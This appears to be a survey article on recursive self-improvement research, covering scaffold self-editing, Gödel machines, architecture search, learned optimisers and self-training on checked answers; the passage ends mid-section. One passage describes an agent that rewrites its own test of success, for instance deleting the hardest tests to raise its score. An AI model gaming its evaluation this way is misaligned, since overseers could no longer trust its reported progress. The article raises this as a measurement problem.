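# Research on AI self-improvement at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Apple and university labs

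## What counts as self-improvement, and what can be improved

An artificial intelligence (AI) system self-improves when its own outputs help produce lasting changes to itself or its successor. Recursive self-improvement occurs when those changes also make the system better at producing further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the idea in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later gave it a mathematical form, both long before anyone could build such a system. By 2026 the topic had a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the organisers described recursive self-improvement as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems" (ICLR, 2026).

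Whether a given system deserves either name depends on which part of it changed, and on what its makers measured afterwards.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network, which has many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, the network predicts a piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Most leading models use the same architecture, or plan of how the units connect, called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the word being processed.

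The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build such a model in stages. They first collect and clean immense amounts of text, images and code. Pre-training on that material takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a checker, a test outside the model such as running a program or comparing an answer with a known one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no checker exists, developers use human ratings or a model judge, a second model that rates the outputs. A leading system costs hundreds of millions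 of dollars to develop from scratch, which partly explains why so much published work on self-improvement leaves the weights unchanged.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, called the scaffold or "harness", sends it instructions, carries out the actions specified in its output, returns the results, and repeats this until the task ends. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a scaffold as tools, the context assembled for each call to the model, a memory, reusable skills, and the code that coordinates them.

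A bug-fixing agent receives a bug report and a copy of a software project, searches and edits the files, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. Jimenez and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark for this task from real bug reports and developers' repairs in popular Python projects. Patches are scored mechanically. A patch must apply, and tests that failed before it must pass after it (*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, 2026). In 2023, Anthropic's model Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

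### The parts that can change

Seven things about such an agent are open to change.

| Part | What changing it would mean for the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|
| Its answer to one task | The agent tests its draft patch, finds a failure and rewrites the patch |
| Its weights | Developers train the model on those of its own patches that passed the tests |
| Its training data | The model writes new bugs, with tests, for a later version to practise on |
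| Its scaffold | The agent adds a tool to its own program, say one that finds every use of a function |
| The algorithms and chips behind its training | A search program finds faster arithmetic or a better circuit, so the same money trains a stronger model |
| The improver, which proposes changes | The procedure for studying failed repairs and suggesting the next change gets better |
| The test of success | The system rewrites the tests, or the rule for when a bug counts as fixed |

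An agent's rewriting of one patch does not count as self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that a refined answer disappears when the task ends, whereas changes to a scaffold accumulate. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) excludes even a corrected answer that somebody saves, unless the correction also changed something the agent will use again. For example, merging a corrected patch removes a bug from the software but leaves the agent as likely as before to make the same mistake.

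Weights, training data and scaffold all persist from one task to the next, and *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each. Every addition to the scaffold takes up room in the model's input on every later task. Training can damage skills the model already had. Data from the model's own attempts cannot teach it something it never managed in those attempts. The cause of a failure can also be unclear. An agent may have edited the wrong file because it had no search tool, or because the model did not understand the code.

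Of the three, the scaffold takes the fewest resources to change, and the effect can be large. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own program while the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. The agent's score on a human-filtered version of SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

Better algorithms and chips improve AI systems more slowly. The bug-fixing agent's patches would not get better until someone used the savings to train its successor. But Chen, Wang and Qu note that results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that search for new algorithms, do feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

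Improvement is harder to measure when a system can change its own test of success. An agent that deletes the hardest tests, for example, will score higher with exactly the same patches. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) observe in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that once a system alters its own evaluator, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and higher scores may reflect only the new standard. Measuring improvement therefore requires some fixed reference outside the system.

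### Who works on which part

Google had two groups in this field, Google Brain and DeepMind, until Google DeepMind (2023) announced their merger that April. Their characteristic method is automated search, first over network designs and later over algorithms, in which a program scores each candidate. Microsoft Research focuses largely on the feedback that steers a system. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey on Microsoft's research site covering roughly 300 papers, reports that systems improving without human involvement do best where independent, deterministic checkers exist. Microsoft AI, a separate division, builds the company's own models. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, discussed seven of them in an interview covered by eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. On recursive self-improvement (RSI), he said "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should", as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist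 Superintelligence" push* (2025).

Apple's machine-learning researchers have concentrated on training. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), they fine-tuned models on their own unfiltered code, without a checker or a stronger teacher model, which made the models better at programming. Among universities, the University of British Columbia is known for agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, Stanford for models that learn from their own correct reasoning, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for SEAL, a model that writes its own training material.

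### The loop, and what makes it recursive

Underneath these differences lies a common procedure: propose a change, score it, keep it or discard it, and repeat. Zhou and colleagues write one round as

A(t+1) = R( A(t), F(P(A(t))) )

where A(t) is the system in round t, P proposes a changed version, F returns that version together with feedback on it, and R decides what the next round will start from. Suppose the bug-fixing agent studies its failed repairs and proposes a search tool. The version with the tool attempts 50 bugs. If it fixes more of them than its predecessor did, it takes the predecessor's place. The number that settles the matter is the development score. Many systems keep a pool of versions instead of one current version, so that a mediocre agent can still have a good descendant. This is evolutionary search.

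A self-improvement loop needs a score that it can calculate often and with few resources, and this need has shaped the field. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% of them get their score from a check a machine can run, such as a test suite or an answer key. Bug fixing suits this kind of checking very well, while law and history suit it badly.

The formula does not require P to improve. A fixed procedure for proposing changes can keep producing stronger bug fixers for many rounds, which is self-improvement without recursion. Researchers set different requirements for recursion. Zhou and colleagues require only that the updated system go on to make further changes to itself. Liu and colleagues require the mechanism that produces improvements to improve as well. Chen, Wang and Qu reserve the phrase "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also alter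 their own criteria, with no fixed external anchor. The requirement that the improver get better is the most useful, because an experiment can settle whether a system meets it. Reading the code can show that an agent is able to edit itself, but not whether it has become better at doing so.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why the difference matters. The same agent fixes bugs and edits its own program, so a better bug fixer might well be a better improver. Zhang and colleagues state this as a key assumption, and it has some merit, since editing one's own program is a coding task. But a benchmark bug comes with a description of what is wrong, while an agent improving itself must first work out what is worth changing. An agent could get better at fixing bugs without getting better at choosing what to change. The rules for choosing which agent to modify next and for storing the results also stayed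 fixed throughout, so the agent could change only part of the process that improved it.

### Five claims and the experiments behind them

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that a paper on self-improvement can make. Each needs its own experiment, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

The most modest claim is that the final system is better than the initial one. To test this, researchers give both systems the same resources and run them on held-out tasks, which were not used to choose what to keep. The development score, which the loop uses to make those choices, is not enough evidence because keeping the best of many noisy scores creates an apparent improvement even when nothing has improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider an extreme case in which an improver makes 99 useless proposals and the loop accepts any that beats the current score. If the scoring errors are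 independent, the loop will accept about four proposals on average. If the errors are also normally distributed, the development score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise on average, while the expected gain on a held-out test is zero. For an agent with a true bug-fixing rate of 20%, scored on 50 bugs at a time, the illusory gain is roughly 14 percentage points. Real loops reuse the same bugs, so their errors are not independent and this figure is only a reference point.

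The reliability of a final test depends on its grader as well as its tasks. If the model judge that guided the loop scores long, plausible patches too highly and also grades the final test, it will make the same error on new bugs.

A stronger claim is that gains accumulate over rounds. To support it, researchers need to save the system at each round and test every saved version on the same held-out set. Comparing only the first and last versions would not show whether a rise from 20% to 50% came almost entirely from the first change, with dozens of later rounds adding little or nothing.

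A claim that the gains recur requires rerunning the entire loop from the same starting point at least twice, preferably more, and reporting a held-out score for each run and how much the scores vary. Testing one finished agent repeatedly measures how consistent that agent is, but doesn't show whether the loop would find another as good.

A loop with a fixed improver can satisfy all of these. The distinctively recursive claim is that a later improver is better than an earlier one, and the experiment for it is the swap test. Researchers take one starting system and make two copies. They let the earlier improver work on one and the later improver on the other, with the same budget, and run both resulting systems on held-out tasks. Write g(s, I) for the expected held-out gain when improver I works on system s. The improver gain at s is then

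g(s, later improver) − g(s, earlier improver).

Tan and colleagues ran this comparison on their own system. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, an improver gain of 2.3 points.

The two copies must be identical, not just equal in score, because agents with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve. Suppose two bug-fixing agents both score zero, one because its editing tool contains a typing error and the other because its model cannot follow the code. Any competent improver will help the first agent a lot and the second very little. If the earlier improver got the hard case and the later one got the easy case, the later one would look much better even if it were no more capable. An ordinary run has this flaw because the system and its improver change together, so each improver only works on the system from its own round.

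In a related control, Zhang and colleagues compared the full Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and the full system performed better. That is decent evidence that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It is not a swap test, though, because the two runs were soon modifying different agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a swap test with matched budgets in only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver.

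Even a swap test can mislead if it uses only one starting system. A new improver may work only with the system it was developed alongside, or its advantage may come from luckier data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing each improver on several starting systems. The survey also calls for reporting the uncertainty across independent runs and the resources used. It adds that the later improver should produce a positive gain, since otherwise an improver could pass just by doing less damage than its predecessor.

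The most ambitious claim is that improver gains compound, meaning that each generation of improver outdoes the last by a wider margin. This claim underlies talk of runaway progress. If each new improver beat the one before it by the same 2.3 points, every generation would show an improver gain, but the gains would not compound. Showing that they do requires a series of swap tests over a stated number of generations. It also requires reporting the total computing power used, because a lead that widens only with ten times the computing power each generation is a different finding from one that widens without any increase. Accelerating scores on the original task are not enough, since a fixed improver can produce them by reaching a system that is easier to improve.

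## Self-rewriting programs in theory and automated design of learning systems, from 2003

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor better than itself. He called the resulting chain of ever better designs an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats this feedback loop as the conceptual basis of recursive self-improvement.

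The argument leaves open how a machine could know that a new design was better. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the strictest standard, that the machine should prove the new design is better.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs a program with two jobs. One part of the program acts in the outside world, and any ordinary learning algorithm will do for this. The other part searches for mathematical proofs. The program also holds a list of axioms, which describe the hardware instruction by instruction, the program's own starting code, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function, the quantity that the machine should maximise. A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now (time t) until the end of the machine's life (time T):

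u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Searching for proofs uses up some of that life, so u takes the cost of the search into account.

The searcher produces candidate replacement programs along with proofs about them. It stops when it has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the candidate now) > u(keep running the current program)

Control then passes to the candidate, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

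If the axioms are true, every switch raises expected utility. Schmidhuber's main theorem adds that switching is also better than waiting for a better program. A system that accepts every small improvement can get stuck, because a modest gain today may rule out a large one later. The Gödel machine avoids this because the right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the current program might do if left running, including finding a better replacement. The inequality also accounts for a switch's effect on future rewrites, since a rewrite that damaged the proof searcher would spoil them and lower u. Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal", which is a strong phrase for the result. The theorem shows only that the machine would do worse by holding out for a better program, not that no better program exists.

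Nobody has been able to run such a machine usefully. Before adding a search tool to its own program, for example, the bug-fixing agent would have to prove that the tool raises the expected number of bugs fixed. The proof would need axioms that no one knows how to write, about which bugs people will report and how a neural network with billions of weights behaves when it has the tool.

The search is also far too slow to be practical. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. This method is slower than the best proof-writer by only a constant factor, but for a proof-writer of 20 instructions, drawn from a set of 50, that factor is about 10^34. The machine could in principle find a proof that lets it switch to a faster searcher, but it would have to find that first proof with the slow one.

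Even with unlimited computing power, the Gödel machine also could not adopt some useful rewrites, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. This is hard to accept, since engineers routinely adopt improvements because they did well in a test. Later systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rely on tests instead of requiring proofs.

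### A network that designs networks

Google's researchers had already taken that route in 2016, and they gave up self-reference as well. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller writes a design as a sequence of choices. For an image classifier these include the height and width of each layer's filters, the small grids of weights that slide across the picture. A program then builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled photographs. The network's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures, cubed, is the controller's reward R. The controller's weights then move in the direction

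(R − b) × ∇ log P(design)

where P(design) is the probability the controller gave to that design, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the controller's weights, and b is a running average of earlier results. Designs that beat the recent average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this took 28 days, while *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) reports two weeks, so the total was between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days. The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design and 3.46% for a more refined one. The result was partly due to human changes, because the design found by the search had an error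 of 4.47% until Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer. The gain was clearer in predicting the next word of a text, where the search found a component that beat the previous best model by a good margin.

In the 2017 follow-up, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues had the controller design only a small building block, or cell, and stacked copies of it in a layout they had fixed themselves. The search used CIFAR-10 and took 500 GPUs four days. They then used the winning cell for ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs. The resulting network reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published human design, with 28% less computation.

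### How much the search contributed

Random search picks designs at random, trains them and keeps the best. It is equivalent to using a controller that never learns, so comparing it with a trained controller shows how much the learning helps. Zoph and Le made this comparison on their language task, and the trained controller did clearly better. In the 2017 search, however, Zoph and colleagues found random search only slightly worse and called it a hard baseline to beat.

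*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with two newer methods, ENAS and DARTS. Both save computing power through weight sharing, which means training one large network that contains every candidate and reusing its weights instead of training each candidate from scratch. Li and Talwalkar combined weight sharing with random search. On CIFAR-10, their method averaged 2.85% error, compared with a published average of 2.76% for DARTS and 2.89% for the best published ENAS network. On the language task, random search beat both methods in one run but did worse than both in a second run with different random seeds, so the ranking there means little.

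Earlier comparisons made random search look much weaker because they tested so few random designs. The ENAS paper tested only one, and the DARTS paper tested 8 on one task and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar's simpler version of random search, which shares no weights but abandons poor candidates early, tried more than 700 on CIFAR-10. They also checked 12 recent papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

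They did not rerun the 2016 search, so their finding does not overturn Zoph and Le's control, but it fits a simple explanation. According to White and colleagues, the best of k random designs will, on average, fall in the top 100/k per cent. With 700 tries, that is the top 0.14%. If experts have already filled the space with sensible designs, those in the top 0.14% perform almost as well as the best. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods on five datasets and found that many struggled to beat the average random design. In the popular search space it examined most closely, the tricks used to train the final network mattered more than the design the search picked. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends reporting both a single random draw, which measures the quality of the space, and a full random search.

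Google replied that the critics had used small problems and narrow search spaces. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, compared learned and random search on ImageNet in three search spaces of increasing size. They required all designs to run at about the same speed. One learned search used about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random designs.

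| Possible designs | Learned search | Best of 20 random designs | Best of 250 random designs | Earlier published design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^21 | 76.3% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| about 10^28 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| about 10^43 | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

Learning added 0.9 points in the smallest search space and 2.5 in the largest, with roughly equal computation. This contradicts the claim that these methods are no better than chance. However, the learned search barely improved on existing designs (last column), one of which had itself come from an automated search. It did show that a search can reach that level with less expert narrowing of the options beforehand.

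### Evolving the whole learning algorithm

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as many of the experts' choices as possible by searching for complete learning algorithms made of basic mathematical operations. They excluded derivatives and every concept from machine learning, and kept 65 operations of about high-school level, such as multiplying a number by a vector. Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for one example, and Learn uses the correct answer to adjust the memory.

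The search is evolutionary and starts from empty programs. In each cycle it deletes the oldest program in the pool, draws a few at random, copies the best of them, changes the copy and adds it to the pool. A change may insert or delete an instruction, replace a whole function with random instructions, or alter one detail of an instruction. Each processor core could test thousands of programs a second because the training tasks were tiny.

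Random search works poorly in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one program in ten million was acceptable, and evolution found these programs five times as efficiently as random search did. On harder, curved relationships, random search found no acceptable programs. Evolution, given 100 such tasks and the operations that a two-layer network needs, rediscovered both the network and backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back to the weights that caused it.

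Real and colleagues then lifted most restrictions and had the programs tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer network trained in the usual way. The best evolved algorithm scored 84.06% on the final test, against 82.22% for the network, with the same total computing power for discovery and tuning. In that algorithm, the search had rediscovered several known techniques, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training.

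Repeated runs with controls gave the most convincing evidence that evolution was responding to the problem and had not just found a good program by luck. When Real and colleagues cut training short, evolution produced a gradually shrinking step size in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 runs with longer training.

Still, a two-layer network was a very weak baseline by 2020. The programs had no loops and handled one example at a time, which ruled out some standard techniques, and people had to study the winning code by hand before they could tune it for new tasks. Real and colleagues also say that they dropped the requirement, found in earlier proposals including one of Schmidhuber's from 1987, that the programs improve themselves.

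### Learned optimisers

Another group at Google replaced a single piece of the learning process, the optimiser. This is the rule that turns information about errors into changes to a network's weights. The simplest such rule is

new weights = old weights − α × g

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is a step size that someone has to choose. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, put a small neural network in place of α × g. It takes in the gradient, the recent history of the weights and the progress of training, and its output is the change to make.

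This network must itself be trained, which is called meta-training. The procedure makes small random changes to the optimiser's internal numbers, uses each variant to train a model from start to finish, and then shifts the numbers towards the variants that produced the lowest final error. Metz and colleagues repeated this over a huge variety of small tasks involving images, text and other data. Meta-training took about four weeks and 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for about 333 years.

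On 83 test tasks, VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, to reach the same error. It was more than four times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on 14%. Adam had 15 trials to find a good step size on each task, while VeLO had no tuning.

These figures somewhat overstate VeLO's advantage. They count steps, and a neural network does more arithmetic per step than a formula. The test models were small enough to train in under an hour on one chip, and resembled those in meta-training. Meta-training scored VeLO only on the final error, so the error can stall or even rise partway through a run, and someone who stops early may get a poor model. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO also needs the number of training steps in advance, because it uses that number to calculate how much of the run remains. This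 is awkward for anyone who wants to train until the results stop improving.

Learned optimisers are relevant to recursive self-improvement because training an optimiser is itself a training problem, so a finished optimiser, unlike an image classifier, can be used in the process that produced it. In 2021, researchers at Google used learned optimisers to train other learned optimisers, and Metz and colleagues included learned optimisers among VeLO's training tasks. How fast an optimiser trains image or text models is poor evidence of how well it trains other optimisers, because meta-training (training an optimiser) is far less stable than ordinary training. A better test would have an early and a late optimiser each train a copy of the same new optimiser.

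### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

DeepMind researchers applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. In most reinforcement learning methods, the agent predicts something useful, usually its future reward, and people decide what it should predict and how the prediction should guide learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a machine could learn both choices from data, and so find alternatives to concepts that researchers had developed by hand over many years.

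The work culminated in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms". Its learning rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network called the meta-network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain in *disco rl*, the project's web page, that each agent makes some predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network uses the agent's predictions and rewards to compute a loss, the quantity that the agent is trained to reduce. The meta-network therefore determines both what the predictions come to mean and how the agent's behaviour changes.

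The meta-network begins with random weights, so its learning rule is useless at first. Hundreds of agents then learn in parallel with the same rule, each in its own environment. The system uses their performance to calculate a meta-gradient, which shows how to adjust the meta-network so that agents using it would do better. Some of the predictions that emerged were about large rewards coming soon, and others were about how varied the agent's future choices would be.

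The first version of the rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari video games. The researchers then used it, unchanged, to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in its discovery. They called this a zero-shot test because the rule was not adjusted, although the agents still had to learn each game. A second version, Disco103, added those two collections to the discovery set, and the researchers tried both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, and that it worked well in unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions. It also improved as they added more numerous and varied environments to the discovery process.

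This is better evidence of generality than VeLO's 83 tasks, because the new games differed so much from the old ones. It does not show that meta-gradients are the best way to find such rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between the available approaches.

### The part that people kept

People designed the outer search in all of these projects, and it did not change. Zoph and Le's controller got better at proposing designs, but its update formula and list of permitted choices stayed fixed. Evolution in AutoML-Zero could rewrite every line of a learning algorithm, but not the rules for copying and deleting programs. DiscoRL's agents learned by a discovered rule, but researchers designed the meta-gradient method used to discover it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite neural architecture search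 as an example of "weak" recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns.

Good's argument depends on each product being a better designer than the last. A fixed search is adequate for producing better image classifiers, but an image classifier cannot design anything. Language models can design things because they write code, and Google DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve uses them to propose the changes that AutoML-Zero made at random.

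## Models trained on their own checked answers, from 2022

A language model can help improve its successor by writing the examples the successor trains on. By 2022 researchers knew that models answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. Training a model to do this well required worked solutions, which were very expensive for people to write, but problems with known final answers were plentiful. In *STaR*, a paper from Stanford and Google, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model reason through such problems, kept the reasoning that reached the known answer, and trained the model on it.

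### The basic loop

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) needs a pre-trained model, a large set of problems with answers, and about ten worked examples to show the model what reasoning should look like. Each round has four steps.

1. The model attempts every problem, writing its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning that led to a match.
3. On each problem it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in its input as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had managed unaided.
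4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept. The resulting model attempts the problems in the next round.

Suppose the problems are 12 + 34, 27 + 15 and 58 + 67. On the first, the model writes "2 + 4 = 6, then 1 + 3 = 4" and answers 46, so the program keeps its reasoning. On the second, it forgets to carry and answers 32. When given 42 as a hint, it writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1, then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4", and the program keeps that too. On the third, it gets the answer wrong even with the hint, so the problem adds nothing to this round's training data. The original model then trains on the two kept solutions. One of them shows carrying, so the next model has a better chance at 58 + 67.

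Without hints, the model learns only from problems it already solves, and it stops improving once it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues tested this on addition with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It solved under 1% of two-digit sums at first and 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, it generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning.

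On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5% with hints and 68.8% without. GPT-J trained on the answers alone scored 60.0%, and GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-J trained on the answers alone, and the hints made almost no difference.

The method's main weakness is that bad reasoning can reach a right answer. This was rare in addition, but a random guess on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time, and the program keeps the reasoning that came with each correct guess. Sampling more solutions with more randomness increased the share of correct answers that came from faulty reasoning. The method also needs a model that already has some ability at the task. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

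### Agreement in place of known answers

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained a model without using known answers. They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, write 32 solutions to each question, treated the most common final answer as correct, and fine-tuned PaLM on all the solutions that reached it. One question is about the cost of a meal with a $10 appetiser, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Two sampled solutions give $108. A third omits the appetiser and gives $96, so the method excludes it from the training data.

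The table gives PaLM's accuracy before and after this training, both for a single answer and for the most common of many answers.

| Benchmark | Single answer, before | Single answer, after | Most common answer, before | Most common answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
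| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 (does one sentence imply another?) | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

On GSM8K, a single answer from PaLM after training was nearly as accurate as a vote among many of its answers before training. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from PaLM learning to do in one attempt what had previously taken many. This can't explain the whole gain, because voting also became more accurate, and accuracy rose on six benchmarks whose questions weren't used in training.

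Agreement can mislead because it measures consistency rather than correctness. Random slips produce many different wrong answers, but a systematic error produces the same one repeatedly. If PaLM usually left out the appetiser, $96 would win the vote and training would reinforce the mistake. Huang and colleagues found that on GSM8K larger majorities were more often right, so wrong answers contributed relatively few training examples. But they needed GSM8K's known answers to establish this, and someone using the method on questions without known answers could not check it.

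Repeating the procedure would probably make the problem worse. Huang and colleagues ran only one round of training, and they suspected that it had made PaLM's outputs less varied. If so, agreement among outputs in a second round would be weaker evidence of correctness. *Better, Faster* (2026) compared majority answers with known answers as labels for newer models, and the majority answers did only slightly worse.

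### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to training on checked answers. They simplified an earlier method called Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which samples a large batch of outputs and then fine-tunes on it several times, raising the quality threshold each time. When a checker only marks outputs right or wrong, there is no threshold to raise. Their version, ReST-EM, samples solutions, discards the wrong ones, fine-tunes the original model on the rest and repeats, much like STaR without hints. They also showed why this should work.

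Write p(y | x; θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it does not. The model's success rate on x is

S(x; θ) = Σ_y p(y | x; θ) r(x, y)

and the objective is to make log S(x; θ), added up over all the training problems, as large as possible. The sum over y covers every text the model could write, so nobody can calculate it. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method in statistics, gets round such sums by raising a lower bound instead. Take any probability distribution q that covers only correct solutions. Then

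log S(x; θ) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they move apart.

The E-step holds the weights at their current values, θ_t, and picks the q that makes the bound as high as possible. This is

q(y | x) = p(y | x; θ_t) r(x, y) / S(x; θ_t)

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the others scaled up to fill the gap. If a model produces one correct solution 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, q gives them 25% and 75%. Sampling from the model and throwing away whatever the checker rejects yields draws from exactly this distribution, so filtering carries out the E-step.

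The M-step holds q fixed and changes the weights to raise the bound, which amounts to maximising

Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x; θ)

or the average log-probability of the solutions that survived the filter. Ordinary fine-tuning on those solutions does this. After the E-step the bound exactly equals log S, so when the M-step raises the bound it must raise the objective too.

This guarantee covers only the training problems and assumes each step is exact. A real loop has a limited number of samples, and most of the correct ones come from easy problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 3% of the time, 32 samples of each yield about 29 correct solutions to the first and one to the second, although the objective weights the two problems equally. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem.

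They tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS for training. On MATH, most of the largest model's gain came in the first round, and its test accuracy was 41% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks. Overfitting is the likely cause, because accuracy on the training problems kept rising for both datasets and APPS had only about a third as many problems as MATH.

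Singh and colleagues also reported that larger models gained more. On MATH, a smaller PaLM 2 improved by 5.94 points and the largest by 6.34. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. These differences are too small to be strong evidence. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat runs, and in another experiment 4,000 training questions gave slightly worse results than 2,000, which they said might be due to random variation. It is safer to conclude only that gains did not shrink as model size increased, whereas they had in earlier work on GSM8K.

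One control comes close to testing whether an improved model writes better training data than the original. Every round of ReST-EM fine-tunes the same original model, so the rounds differ only in which model wrote the solutions. Singh and colleagues drew three times the usual number of solutions from the original model and fine-tuned once, which gave 40.3% on MATH. Three ordinary rounds, with about the same total sampling, gave 41.9%. The improved model apparently produced better training data, but the difference was 1.6 points and each method was run only once.

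### Tree search in rStar-Math

Sampling whole solutions fails on problems that the model almost never solves, and it doesn't catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Microsoft's Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both weaknesses in *rStar-Math* by checking solutions step by step. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each, a solver that proposes steps and a scorer that judges them. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) had already retrained such a pair using tree search.

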